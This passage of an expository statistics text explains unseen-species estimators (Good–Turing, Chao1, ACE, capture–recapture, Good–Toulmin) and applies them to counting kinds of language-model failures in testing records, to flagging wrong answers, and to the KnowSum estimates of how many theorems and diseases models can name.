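For the question about oil producers, this comes to 22.0%, close to the assumed 21%. SHADE also builds a network in which answers have stronger links the more they imply one another, and uses the network's structure to make a second estimate of the number of meanings. It takes a weighted average of the two estimates when coverage is high, and uses a formula that stays close to the larger estimate when coverage is low.

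The experiments compared these counts with the number of meanings found in 100 answers to the same question. With five answers, SHADE was off by 2.9 meanings on average, compared with 3.7 for Good–Turing and 4.2 for counting only the meanings observed. Even 100 answers probably leave out some rare meanings, so the true errors may be larger.

Better counting helped less with flagging wrong answers. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher warning score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over four sets of questions, SHADE scored 0.694 with five answers, against 0.671 for plain entropy. It did best with eight answers, scoring 0.709 against 0.703, but still ranked the wrong answer below the right one almost three times in ten. With ten answers it scored lower than entropy, at 0.694 against 0.705.

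McCabe and Huang found a similar pattern with five models and six sets of questions. Several improved entropy estimators, including SENECA, flagged wrong answers better than plain semantic entropy. The improved estimators had nearly identical AUCs, differing by at most about 0.0006. McCabe and Huang point out that flagging wrong answers doesn't strictly test how well a method estimates entropy.

More fundamentally, a better estimate of the missing mass can't fix this because a low missing mass means that the model repeats itself, and a model can repeat a mistake. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, every answer was a singleton, so f1/n was 100% and the method would have flagged a problem. If the model had given the first wrong date three times, f1/n would have been zero. The estimate uses only the model's answers and doesn't check them against the facts.

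Conversely, a high missing mass can be mistaken for a fault in the model. A model asked to name any mathematical theorem may give a different correct answer every time, which makes its missing mass high.

Noorani and colleagues set the cut-off using questions whose answers they know, because what a model tends to say can differ from what is true. If the model is often consistently wrong on those questions, they loosen the cut-off until enough of the sets contain the right answer. But the resulting guarantee is an average over similar questions, and a 95% target still allows 5% of the sets to miss the right answer. A set with the "everything else" label can't miss it, so all the misses occur on questions where the estimated missing mass was too low to add that label.

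## Estimating how many kinds remain undiscovered

A developer who has to repair failures one kind at a time would want to know how many undiscovered kinds make up the 2.4% missing mass in the invented sample. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao showed that the counts of singletons and doubletons together give a lower limit on that number.

### Chao's lower bound

Suppose a kind turns up λ times on average in samples of this size. If cases arrive independently at a steady rate, its actual count follows a Poisson distribution. The kind is absent with probability e^(−λ), appears once with probability λe^(−λ) and appears twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these probabilities over all kinds gives the average number of undiscovered kinds (f0), singletons and doubletons:

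average f0 = Σ e^(−λ)

average f1 = Σ λe^(−λ)

average f2 = ½ Σ λ²e^(−λ)

Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*, link the three sums through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any numbers a and b, the square of Σab is at most Σa² × Σb². With a = e^(−λ/2) and b = λe^(−λ/2), the product ab is λe^(−λ), so the square of the average f1 is at most the average f0 times twice the average f2. Therefore

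average f0 ≥ (average f1)² / (2 × average f2)

Chao1 uses the observed counts in place of the averages. For the invented sample, this gives an estimated 36 undiscovered kinds, or 96 in total.

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, also derive the bound in a way that is easier to picture. The 24 singleton kinds together make up about 1.6% of failures, as estimated from the doubletons, so each makes up about one failure in 1,500. The undiscovered kinds together make up about 2.4%. If they are on average no more common than the singletons, there must be at least 36 of them.

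The Cauchy–Schwarz step is an equality only if all kinds are equally likely, which almost never happens. But Chao and Colwell show that the estimate is nearly right if the undiscovered kinds are about as probable, on average, as the singletons. The probabilities of the common kinds can vary widely, because those kinds contribute almost nothing to any of the three sums. If there is a long tail of very rare kinds, the true number is higher than 36.

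Chance variation in f1 and f2 tends to push the formula up, and without doubletons it has no value at all. The bias-corrected form deals with both problems:

f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1)) = (24 × 23)/(2 × 9) ≈ 31

This lowers the total to about 91. Chao and Colwell also describe a correction that uses f3 and f4 to estimate part of what the bound leaves out. It raises the 36 to about 42.

In the invented sample, the 95% confidence interval for the number of undiscovered kinds runs from 13 to 101. The interval reflects how much the Chao1 estimate would vary between samples of this size, so the true number could be above 101. It could also be below the estimate of 36, because the inequality holds only on average. When kinds are equally likely, Chao1 overestimates in roughly half of all samples.

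The missing mass estimate implies that only two or three of the next 100 failures should be of new kinds, yet the richness estimate implies that more than a third of all kinds are still undiscovered. A tester who reports only the missing mass therefore makes the work look nearly finished, and reporting only the richness makes it look far from finished.

If failures cluster within sessions, testers can count the sessions in which each kind appears instead of individual failures. They replace f1 and f2 with the numbers of kinds found in exactly one and exactly two sessions, and multiply the result by (T − 1)/T, where T is the number of sessions. Ecologists call this version Chao2.

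### The jackknife and ACE

The jackknife leaves out one case at a time, as Good–Turing does. Removing a case reduces the number of kinds in the sample only if the case was a singleton, so samples of 999 would contain 0.024 fewer kinds on average. The jackknife assumes that the number of kinds a sample misses is proportional to 1/n, so the number still missing is 999 times this difference. That is about 24, or f1, which brings the estimated total to 84. A second-order version includes a term in 1/n² and adds about 2f1 − f2 to the observed number, for a total of 100. The first-order estimate can never be more than double the observed number of kinds, however many there really are.

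Another way to estimate the total number of kinds is to divide the number observed by the estimated coverage. Here that gives 60/0.976, or only 61.5, because the 16 common kinds account for most of the coverage. ACE, the abundance-based coverage estimator, therefore sets aside kinds seen more than ten times. The remaining 44 rare kinds have 86 cases, including 24 singletons, so their coverage C is 1 − 24/86, or 72.1%. If the rare kinds were all equally likely, there would be 44/0.721, or about 61, rare kinds in total.

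They aren't equally likely, so ACE adds (f1/C) × γ². Here γ is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the kinds' probabilities divided by their mean, which *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012) explains for an earlier coverage-based estimator of Chao's. ACE estimates its square from the rare kinds as

γ² = (61 × Σ i(i − 1)fi) / (86 × 85) − 1

and sets negative values to zero. The sum runs over kinds seen up to ten times and comes to 154, so γ² is about 0.29 and the correction adds 9.5 kinds. With the 16 common kinds, the total is about 87.

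All these estimates lie between 84 and 102. Their agreement is weak evidence that the true total is near 100, because all the methods extrapolate from the same few low counts.

### Why a sample can't set an upper limit

Suppose the model also has a million other kinds of failure that together make up one failure in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 failures would have a 99% chance (0.99999^1,000) of containing none of them. The testers would almost certainly get the same kind of table whether there were 96 kinds or a million more.

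This rules out any finite upper limit that holds for every population. Suppose a method gives an upper limit that is correct 95% of the time, whatever the population. When the million extra kinds exist, its limit must exceed a million in at least 95% of samples. But 99% of samples from that population look exactly like samples from the population without the extra kinds, so the limit must exceed a million about as often there too. The same argument works with a billion extra kinds, or any other number.

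A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. With 10 million failures, the testers would see about 100 of the extra kinds, but we could then imagine even rarer kinds. Rajaraman and colleagues call the general problem "ill-posed" for this reason. Chao's lower bound still holds, because unseen kinds can only raise the true number. An upper limit on the missing mass also still holds, as the million extra kinds increase that mass by only 0.001 percentage points.

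A widely used model could easily produce the extra kinds of failure in practice. If it fails on one prompt in 50, a billion prompts would lead to about 200 failures from this group, nearly all of different kinds.

### What extra assumptions buy

We can put an upper limit on the number of kinds if none is rarer than some floor. If every kind makes up at least one failure in 10,000, there can be at most 10,000 kinds, because their probabilities add up to one. The missing mass tightens this limit for undiscovered kinds, since at most 240 kinds that common can fit within 2.4% of failures. The table repeats the calculation for other floors and for the last section's two upper limits on the missing mass, the approximate 3.6% and the guaranteed 18.5%.

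| Rarest kind allowed | Most undiscovered kinds if the missing mass is 2.4% | 3.6% | 18.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 2,000 | 48 | 72 | 370 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 240 | 360 | 1,850 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 24,000 | 36,000 | 185,000 |

The result depends almost entirely on the floor, the minimum frequency assumed for each kind, and the sample contains no information about it. A database has a natural floor because any value that occurs fills at least one row, but nothing comparable limits how rare a language model's failures can be. Testers can still use the table if they limit the claim to kinds above a chosen frequency. If the missing mass is at most 3.6%, at most 360 undiscovered kinds can each make up one failure in 10,000 or more, no matter how many rarer kinds exist. I'd guess that this number is usually more useful to a developer anyway, because it concerns failures that users will meet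 fairly often.

Rajaraman and colleagues calculate how well anyone can estimate richness when such a floor exists. If the floor is 1/k, a sample much smaller than k can miss most of the kinds. With k = 10,000 and 1,000 cases, counting the observed kinds can fall short by about 9,000. Once the sample size reaches k, the worst shortfall from counting is 37% of k. For extremely large samples, Chao's formula reduces the worst typical error to about 5% of k. An estimator built from Chebyshev polynomials achieves the best possible rate. In simulations with k = 10,000, it outperformed a slightly modified Chao1 on three of four populations and did worse only when all kinds were equally likely.

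Assuming a shape for the tail gives an actual estimate instead of a limit. Chiu (2023), in *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model*, assumes that the kinds' frequencies follow a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose parameter α is large when kinds are nearly equally likely and small when many are very rare. The number of undiscovered kinds is then

f1²/(2f2) × (1 + 1/α), with α = (4f2² − 3f1f3)/(3f1f3 − 2f2²)

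This would close the gap that Chao1 leaves, but the result depends heavily on a few records. If the invented sample had two kinds seen three times, α would be 7 and the estimate 41. With three such kinds, α would be 0.45 and the estimate 115. The sample actually has five, which makes α negative, and a gamma distribution does not allow that. Chiu's stabilised version limits the correction to half of the Chao1 figure and gives 54 undiscovered kinds. An estimator by Lanumteang and Böhning, derived from the same model, gives 101.

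Chiu tested several estimators on simulated populations of 1,000 kinds, drawing 1,000 samples of each size. The average estimates of the total were:

| Population | Cases | Kinds seen | Chao1 | First-order jackknife | Chao–Bunge (gamma) | Chiu (gamma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1,000 | 633 | 1,006 | 1,002 | 1,009 | 1,025 |
| Equally likely | 2,000 | 864 | 1,001 | 1,135 | 1,000 | 1,006 |
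| Log-normal | 1,000 | 481 | 783 | 738 | 1,896 | 907 |
| Log-normal | 8,000 | 923 | 979 | 1,034 | 977 | 995 |
| Power law | 1,000 | 389 | 786 | 629 | 2,127 | 944 |
| Power law | 8,000 | 923 | 994 | 1,081 | 1,015 | 1,001 |

Chao1 underestimated the number of kinds in the uneven populations, but it improved steadily with more data. Its 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only 7% of the log-normal samples with 1,000 cases. When all kinds were equally likely, the jackknife was almost exactly right with 1,000 cases but got worse when the sample doubled. The Chao–Bunge estimator fits a gamma distribution using all the counts. Its average was far too high because of a few extremely high estimates from small samples.

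Chiu's own estimator did well throughout, but these populations are easy for it. Even the rarest kind in the power-law population makes up about one in 5,300 cases, so a sample of 8,000 includes most of the rare kinds.

### Comparing two testers' lists

Two testers who search separately can estimate the total number of kinds from how much their finds overlap. Ecologists developed this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

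Suppose Ana finds 30 kinds of failure and Ben finds 24, with 12 on both lists. Ben found 12 of Ana's 30, or 40%. If his chance of finding a kind doesn't depend on whether Ana found it, he found about 40% of all kinds, so there are 24/0.4 = 60. In general, with lists of n1 and n2 kinds and m in common, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is

n1 × n2 / m

The two lists contain 42 different kinds between them, which leaves 18 undiscovered. Chapman's correction reduces the bias when the overlap is small and still works when m is zero:

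(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Here it gives (31 × 25)/13 − 1, or about 59. A single list isn't enough for such an estimate, because Ana couldn't tell from hers alone whether her 30 kinds were half of 60 or 5% of 600.

Matching the two lists takes judgment, since the testers may describe the same failure differently. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) gives a method that avoids matching when two inspectors examine the same series of items. It uses only the number of defects each inspector found in each item. If the two counts tend to rise and fall together, the inspectors must be finding many of the same defects. The average number of defects per item is the product of the inspectors' average counts divided by the covariance of the counts.

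Throwing away the matches makes the estimate less precise. In simulations with 10 defects per item and detection rates of 40% and 70%, the estimate's standard deviation was 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500. The method also assumes that the number of defects per item follows a Poisson distribution. If some items are much more defective than others, the two counts also rise together for that reason, and the estimate is too low.

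### When the lists are not independent

Independence is a strong assumption for people or programs that test the same model. If the true number of kinds is 60 but Ana and Ben swap tips, they may have 20 kinds in common instead of 12, and the estimate falls from 60 to 36. If they divide the work, with Ana testing coding and Ben testing medical advice, they may have only four in common, and the estimate rises to 180.

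Unequal detectability biases the estimate down even if the testers work independently. Suppose there are 100 kinds. Each tester has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy kinds, and a 10% chance of finding each of the other 80. Each list then contains 26 kinds on average, with 17 in common, almost all of them easy. The estimate is 26²/17, or about 40. The overlap is large because both testers find most of the easy kinds, so their search looks nearly complete even though they miss most of the hard ones.

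*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes how software engineers have used the method since 1992. That year, Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs, treating the defects each inspector found as one capture. They couldn't check their estimates at the time because they didn't know the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later put between 15 and 29 known defects back into each of four requirements documents and had professionals inspect the documents, so they could compare the estimates with a true count.

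With so few defects, chance can change the estimate a lot. Two inspectors who each find 10 of 20 defects should share five on average, but the estimate is 25 if they share four and about 17 if they share six.

The same group's earlier work on mathematics textbooks shows how two lists can unintentionally overlap less than independent lists would. Takamatsu and colleagues extracted citations between results by label and by name. Textbook authors usually need only one of the two to cite a result, so a citation on one list was less likely to be on the other. Name matching also produced false links. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, and the estimated total was 26,865 citations, with a standard error of 1,132. Both problems push the estimate up, but there was no complete list of citations for measuring by how much.

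Takamatsu and colleagues did have a complete list for their 2026 study of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. An AI system wrote most of the proof, which had about 175,000 files. When Lean compiles a file, it records which definitions and theorems the file uses. In 1,000 randomly chosen files from a consolidated version, the compiled records contained 74,660 uses of material from other files. The researchers treated these records as both the first list and the ground truth, and made the second list with a simple program that searched the source text for names.

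The simple text search proposed 14,704 uses, of which 12,025 were real. The two-list estimate was therefore 74,660 × 14,704/12,025, or about 91,300, which is 1.22 times the truth. A more careful search, with a smaller share of false matches, gave 1.14 times the truth. Because the first list is complete, each ratio is 1 divided by the share of proposed matches that are correct, which for the simple search is 1/0.818. The simple search found only 16% of the real uses, but this does not affect the ratio.

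The test therefore doesn't show how well the method works when both lists are incomplete, but it does show that a confidence interval can be very misleading. The usual 95% interval for the simple search ran from 90,654 to 91,930, far above 74,660, because it allowed for chance but not for false matches. A red team that mistakes paraphrases for new failures would inflate its estimate in the same way.

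Even the more careful search missed 40,949 of the 74,660 uses. Some of the missed uses have no name in the source text because Lean creates them during compilation. A second text search would miss those too, so the overlap between the two searches would not reveal that they exist.

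## Predicting how much more testing would find

Testers who can collect another 500 or 1,000 failures need to know how many new kinds those failures would reveal. This is easier to estimate than the total number of undiscovered kinds, because almost none of the extremely rare kinds that make the total so uncertain would appear in the new sample.

This was Corbet's question to Fisher. He had trapped 118 butterfly species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, up to 6 species trapped 15 times. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce his table along with a forecast for another two years of trapping, which alternately adds and subtracts the counts:

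118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

Fisher's 1943 answer assumed a particular distribution of species frequencies. I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin showed in 1956 that the alternating sum needs no such assumption.

### The Good–Toulmin formula

The extrapolation factor t is the size of the future sample divided by the size of the present one, so t = 1 for a second expedition as long as the first. Good and Toulmin's forecast of the number of new kinds is

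f1·t − f2·t² + f3·t³ − f4·t⁴ + …

In the Poisson model behind Chao's bound, a kind that turns up λ times on average is absent from the present sample with probability e^(−λ). It turns up tλ times on average in the future sample, so it appears there at least once with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The average number of new kinds is therefore

Σ e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ))

The second factor equals the series tλ − (tλ)²/2! + (tλ)³/3! − … Multiplying it out gives a sum of terms such as −t² × Σ e^(−λ)λ²/2!, where Σ e^(−λ)λ²/2! is the average number of doubletons. The other terms match the other frequency counts in the same way. Replacing the averages with the observed counts gives the formula.

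In the invented sample, t is 1/1,000 for one more case, and the formula gives 0.024, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. If new kinds kept appearing at that rate, another 1,000 failures would reveal 24 new kinds. The formula's later terms correct for the slowdown in discovery as fewer kinds remain unseen.

With half as much data again, the forecast is 12 − 2 + 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1, or about 10 new kinds. For a second sample of 1,000 (t = 1), it is 24 − 8 + 5 − 4 + 3 = 20. The terms for the 16 common kinds cancel at t = 1, partly by luck, because half of these kinds have odd counts and half have even counts. If one of them had turned up 57 times instead of 58, the forecast would have been 22.

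Eriksson shows how to put a margin of error on such a forecast. The formula gives each observed kind a weight, such as +t for a singleton and −t² for a doubleton. The estimated variance of the error is the forecast plus the sum of the squared weights. At t = 1 every weight is +1 or −1, so the variance is the number of observed kinds plus the forecast. For the invented sample, the variance is 60 + 20 = 80, so the standard deviation is about 9 and the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 38 new kinds. At t = 0.5 the interval runs from about 2 to 19. The forecast of 75 new species from Corbet's data has a standard deviation of at least 23, counting only the 435 species in the table.

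These intervals are wide, but for t up to 1 there isn't much room for improvement. Eriksson proves that with 1,000 cases and t = 1, the formula's typical error is at most about 45 kinds for any population, and that no method can guarantee an error below about 32.

The formula also works when each observation is a session that can contain several kinds of failure, though its worst-case error grows with the number of kinds a session can contain. Nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to compute intervals for such data. As a rough check, Eriksson suggests counting the pairs of kinds that first turned up in the same session. If such pairs are few compared with the number of kinds found, the dependence between kinds is probably negligible.

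### Smoothing the sum

At t = 2, any single forecast from the formula is meaningless, although the formula is still right on average over many samples. A kind seen 21 times adds 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, to the forecast, while one seen 22 times subtracts twice as much. The common kinds in the invented sample turned up 57 times on average, and a kind seen 57 times adds 2⁵⁷, which is more than 10¹⁷.

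Dropping the later terms doesn't solve the problem, because the sum jumps about from the start:

| Terms kept | Sum at t = 2 | Weight in the smoothed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13.2% |
| 1 | 48 | 32.9% |
| 2 | 16 | 32.9% |
| 3 | 56 | 16.5% |
| 4 | −8 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 88 | 0.4% |

The sums swing above and below a plausible value, so averaging them cancels much of the error. The weights in the last column are the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on heads in five tosses of a coin that lands heads a third of the time. The weighted average is about 30 new kinds.

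Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, a paper whose title Orlitsky and colleagues later reused, arrived at this method from a classical technique for taming oscillating series. In general, the coin is tossed k times and lands heads with probability 1/(t + 1). A kind seen s times then has the weight

h_s = −(−t)^s × P(Bin(k, 1/(t + 1)) ≥ s)

where the last factor is the probability of at least s heads. With t = 2 and k = 5, the weights for kinds seen one to five times are 1.74, −2.16, 1.68, −0.72 and 0.13. Kinds seen more often have no weight at all, so the common failures can no longer spoil the forecast.

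A small k biases the forecast, and a large k gives the wild terms too much weight. Efron and Thisted chose k by judgment. Orlitsky and colleagues derived a rule that sets k to half the base-2 logarithm of nt²/(t − 1), rounded up. For 1,000 failures and t = 2, this gives k = 6 and a forecast of 31. They also found that using a coin with probability 2/(t + 2) gives a better guarantee. This method needs only four tosses here and forecasts 31 or 32.

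The close agreement between these versions is weak evidence that they are accurate. By Eriksson's variance formula, the forecast of 30 has a standard deviation of about 12, so the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 55 before allowing for bias. At t = 10, the rule gives k = 7 and a forecast of 71, with a standard deviation of 76.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothed forecasts work somewhat beyond t = 1 for every population. They measure the error as a share of n × t, the largest number of new kinds that the future sample could contain. On this scale, the forecasts' mean squared error is at most a constant times n^(−1/t). For any method, the worst-case error is at least another constant times n^(−c/t) once t exceeds some constant, where c is also a constant. The worst-case error can therefore shrink to zero as n grows only if t grows more slowly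 than log n.

For a fixed accuracy, the extrapolation factor t can grow in proportion to log n, where n is the number of cases tested. Increasing n from 1,000 to a million therefore only doubles how far testers can extrapolate.

The proof of the limit relies on the difficulty of estimating richness, the total number of kinds. Suppose no kind is rarer than one case in 10,000. A future sample of several hundred thousand cases would contain practically every kind, so adding an accurate forecast of the new kinds in it to the number already observed would give the total. But earlier work had shown that any estimate of the total from a small sample has a minimum error. Accurate forecasts too far ahead would make a smaller error possible, so no method can produce them reliably. Populations that yield nearly the same low counts now can differ greatly in what they yield later.

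Measuring error against n × t also makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. With 1,000 failures and t = 2, the bound for the better coin allows a typical error of about 250 new kinds, which is an eighth of the possible 2,000 but eight times the forecast. A version of the bound that accounts for how few kinds there are lowers this to about 40, which is still more than the forecast.

Eriksson's own method has a computer search for the weights that minimise a bound on the worst-case error. He tested it by drawing samples of about 1,000 cases from known populations and counting how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true number of new kinds:

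| Population | Smoothed, t = 2 | Eriksson, t = 2 | Smoothed, t = 5 | Eriksson, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 kinds, frequency inversely proportional to rank | 77% | 96% | 1% | 95% |
| Words of *Hamlet*, drawn at random | 86% | 95% | 15% | 96% |
| US surnames | 48% | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| 5,000 equally likely kinds | 79% | 95% | 10% | 78% |

The smoothed intervals fail because they account for chance but not for bias, which dominates by t = 5. Eriksson's intervals also leave out bias. His weights usually keep it small, but not for the equally likely kinds. A tester forecasting at t = 2 or more should probably use his method, though it was not the most accurate on every real dataset he tried.

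### What an assumption about the tail adds

To forecast much further, testers must assume something about kinds too rare to have turned up. Favaro and Naulet (2021), in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations*, assume a power law, in which the number of kinds with a probability above x grows like x^(−α) as x shrinks. If K is the number of kinds observed, the forecast is then

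K × ((1 + t)^α − 1)

They estimate α by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed counts most probable. Eriksson recommends the simpler singleton ratio that gave 0.4 for the invented sample. In his tests, it fairly consistently produced somewhat better forecasts.

Under this assumption the logarithm of t can grow almost as fast as n^(α/2), which allows far larger factors than log n does. In Favaro and Naulet's simulations of a population with α = 0.5, their method's typical error at t = 10 was 14% of the average number of new kinds, compared with 71% for the best of three smoothed forecasts. Their method also did better on real data from books, Wikipedia, email and Twitter, but they chose data with power-law tails and say the results don't make it preferable in general.

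For the invented sample, the power law predicts 11 new kinds at t = 0.5, 19 at t = 1 and 33 at t = 2. These figures hardly differ from the forecasts made without any assumption about the tail. The power-law assumption starts to matter at larger t. If a deployed model answers a billion prompts and fails on one in 50, it will produce 20 million failures, so t = 20,000. The power law then predicts about 3,100 new kinds if α is 0.4, but 1,100 if it is 0.3 and 8,400 if it is 0.5.

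The tail can also change shape at frequencies too low for the sample to reach. Favaro and Naulet simulated populations in which the most common kinds follow one power law and the rest follow a steeper one with fewer rare kinds. When the change came just beyond what 1,000 cases could reveal, their method estimated α from the common kinds and forecast far too many new kinds at t = 50. They warn that data can refute a power law but never establish it, so a tester needs a reason beyond the data to assume one. Extreme-value theory, which later work uses to forecast harmful outputs, has the same problem.

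### The words Shakespeare didn't use

Efron and Thisted used these methods to estimate how many new words would turn up if someone found more of Shakespeare's writing. His known works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 distinct words, counting "girl" and "girls" separately. Of the distinct words, 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice.

Good–Toulmin predicts 11,430 new words in a second body of work as large as the first. Smoothing with k = 9 gives 11,441, and Fisher's model, which assumes a gamma distribution, gives 11,483. Efron and Thisted put the standard deviation of the Good–Toulmin forecast at 178. Eriksson's formula gives about 207 because it also allows for chance in what the new works would contain.

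The methods diverge as t grows. At t = 10, smoothing with k = 9 gives 45,188 new words, while Fisher's model gives 57,704. Smoothing with k = 19 gives 53,867, with a standard deviation of more than 700,000. To see what the data could support without a model, Efron and Thisted searched all populations whose average frequency counts lay within about one standard deviation of the observed counts, and found the smallest and largest number of new words among them:

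| Extrapolation factor t | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| No limit | 35,554 | No limit |

The lower figure supports their best-known conclusion, that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used. The upper figure shows how quickly a forecast stops being useful, even with a sample of nearly 900,000 words. Fisher's model fits the observed counts extremely well, but so do other populations that would yield far fewer new words.

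In 1985, the scholar Gary Taylor announced that he had found an unknown poem by Shakespeare in Oxford. Thisted and Efron tested their forecast against its vocabulary, and *Statistics [02]: Shakespear's New Poem* (2021) reproduces their figures. The poem has 429 words, so t is 0.000485 and the expected number of new words is 14,376 × 0.000485, or 6.97. The poem contains 9 new words, and if the forecast is right, chance would produce 9 or more about 27% of the time.

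The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With 7 words expected, any count from 2 to 13 would have been unsurprising. The poem's authorship was also disputed, so a large miss could have meant either that the method was wrong or that Shakespeare didn't write the poem. Time magazine quoted one professor who called it "second-rate, hack work".

Thisted and Efron also tried the test on seven other pieces, adjusting each forecast for the number of fairly rare words in the piece. A poem by Christopher Marlowe contained 10 words new to Shakespeare's works, against 10.12 expected, so another author's work can pass the test. A poem by John Donne contained 17, against 8.06 expected. The forecasts fitted two of the four Shakespeare pieces poorly, with 1 new word against 3.98 expected and 14 against 7.89. A single poem isn't like a random sample of everything its author wrote, and Efron and Thisted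 had cautioned in 1976 that their forecasts would not apply if the newly found text consisted of business letters.

Even the count of 9 depends on the edition. Sams and Matthews give the count as 10 for the Oxford text in *On the use of Thisted & Efron’s technique to determine authorship*, an unfinished draft from the 1980s.

The poem also tested only the first term of the formula, because the later terms are negligible at such a small t. The forecast is then just the Good–Turing estimate multiplied by 429. A perfect match would not have shown whether the forecast of 11,430 words for t = 1 was accurate, let alone a forecast for t = 10.

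### Checking a forecast on held-out data

Testers can check a forecast at a more useful factor by pretending they stopped early. They use the first part of their records to forecast how many new kinds of failure the rest should contain, then count how many it does contain. If they have 1,000 failures, forecasting from the first 500 gives a check at t = 1, and forecasting from the first 250 gives one at t = 3.

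Orlitsky and colleagues did this with *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. The smoothed formula already gave a good estimate of the total number of distinct words from a fifth of the play (t = 4), whether they picked the words at random or took them from the beginning. But that total includes the words already seen, so its percentage error is smaller than that of the forecast of new words.

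Testers who hold out the later records check both the formula and whether the future resembles the past. If they shuffle the records first, they check only the formula, because shuffling makes the two parts resemble each other. Eriksson compared the two approaches on messages from a social network and got completely different results. Methods that did well on shuffled messages did not necessarily do well on messages in their true order. The same is likely to be true of red-teaming records.

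A check on a small sample will catch only large errors. A random half of the invented sample would contain about 45 of the 60 kinds on average, so the other half would add about 15. By Eriksson's formula, the gap between forecast and count has a standard deviation of √(45 + 15), or about 8, so a forecast of 15 followed by a count of 5 would not be clear evidence that anything was wrong.

A successful check at t = 3 gives some support for forecasting from 1,000 failures to another 3,000, but not for going much further. Even that forecast goes somewhat beyond what the check tested, because the new kinds among failures 1,001 to 4,000 will mostly be rarer than those among failures 251 to 1,000, and the check can't show whether the tail changes shape between those ranges. KnowSum, the method that Li, Xin and colleagues use to estimate how many theorems a model knows, extrapolates to t = 100. At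 t = 10, the Shakespeare data were consistent with both 35,000 and 86,000 new words.

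## Estimating what a model knows but has not yet said

Asking a model the same question many times produces a sample of what it knows, much as trapping produces a sample of butterflies. Li and colleagues based a method called KnowSum on this comparison. They had nine language models name theorems and diseases instead of asking them, for example, how many theorems they knew, because replies to such questions are often inconsistent or exaggerated.

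KnowSum has five steps:

1. Generate. The tester sends one prompt to the model many times. The theorem prompt asked for 20 names, with variety and some rare examples, and went out 30,000 times. The disease prompt asked for 50 names and went out 3,000 times.
2. Verify. A program looks up each name in reference sources and drops those it can't find. For theorems, it tried Wikipedia, then MathSciNet (a database of mathematical publications), then ProofWiki (a collection of proofs), and stopped at the first match.
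3. Group. Names that lead to the same entry become one kind.
4. Count. The program tallies how many kinds turned up once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Extrapolate. The smoothed forecast predicts how many new kinds a sample t times as large would add. The estimated total is this forecast plus the number observed.

Li and colleagues set t = 100, so their theorem totals are forecasts of how many different theorems a model would have named after another 3 million queries with the same prompt.

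### Results for nine models

The models date from 2023 to 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the figures are mainly useful as a test of the method. These are the results for eight of them, counting only theorems with "theorem" in the name:

| Model | Theorems observed | Estimated total | Seen share | Diseases observed | Estimated total | Seen share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
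| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| LLaMA 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

For nine models, with two ways of counting in each subject, Li and colleagues report 36 shares of estimated knowledge expressed. Of these, 21 are above 50%, 14 are between 20% and 50%, and one is below 20%. Their conclusion that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge is therefore a loose summary.

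Li and colleagues put more weight on comparisons between models. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but its estimated total is lower because more of GPT-4o's theorems appeared only rarely. They find this plausible, since GPT-4o had more training data. Once the answers have been collected, the method needs no further queries to the model, and it works for anything that a program can verify and count.

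To check the forecasts, they shuffled the queries 100 times, made forecasts from a half, a third or a quarter of them, and counted the new kinds in the rest. The forecasts closely matched the counts for both theorems and diseases. Shuffling was appropriate because every query used the same prompt and none depended on an earlier answer, though it would hide trends in red-teaming records. The checks are therefore good evidence that KnowSum can predict how many new kinds somewhat more querying would find. But they only cover t = 1, 2 and 3, while the totals in the table use t = 100.

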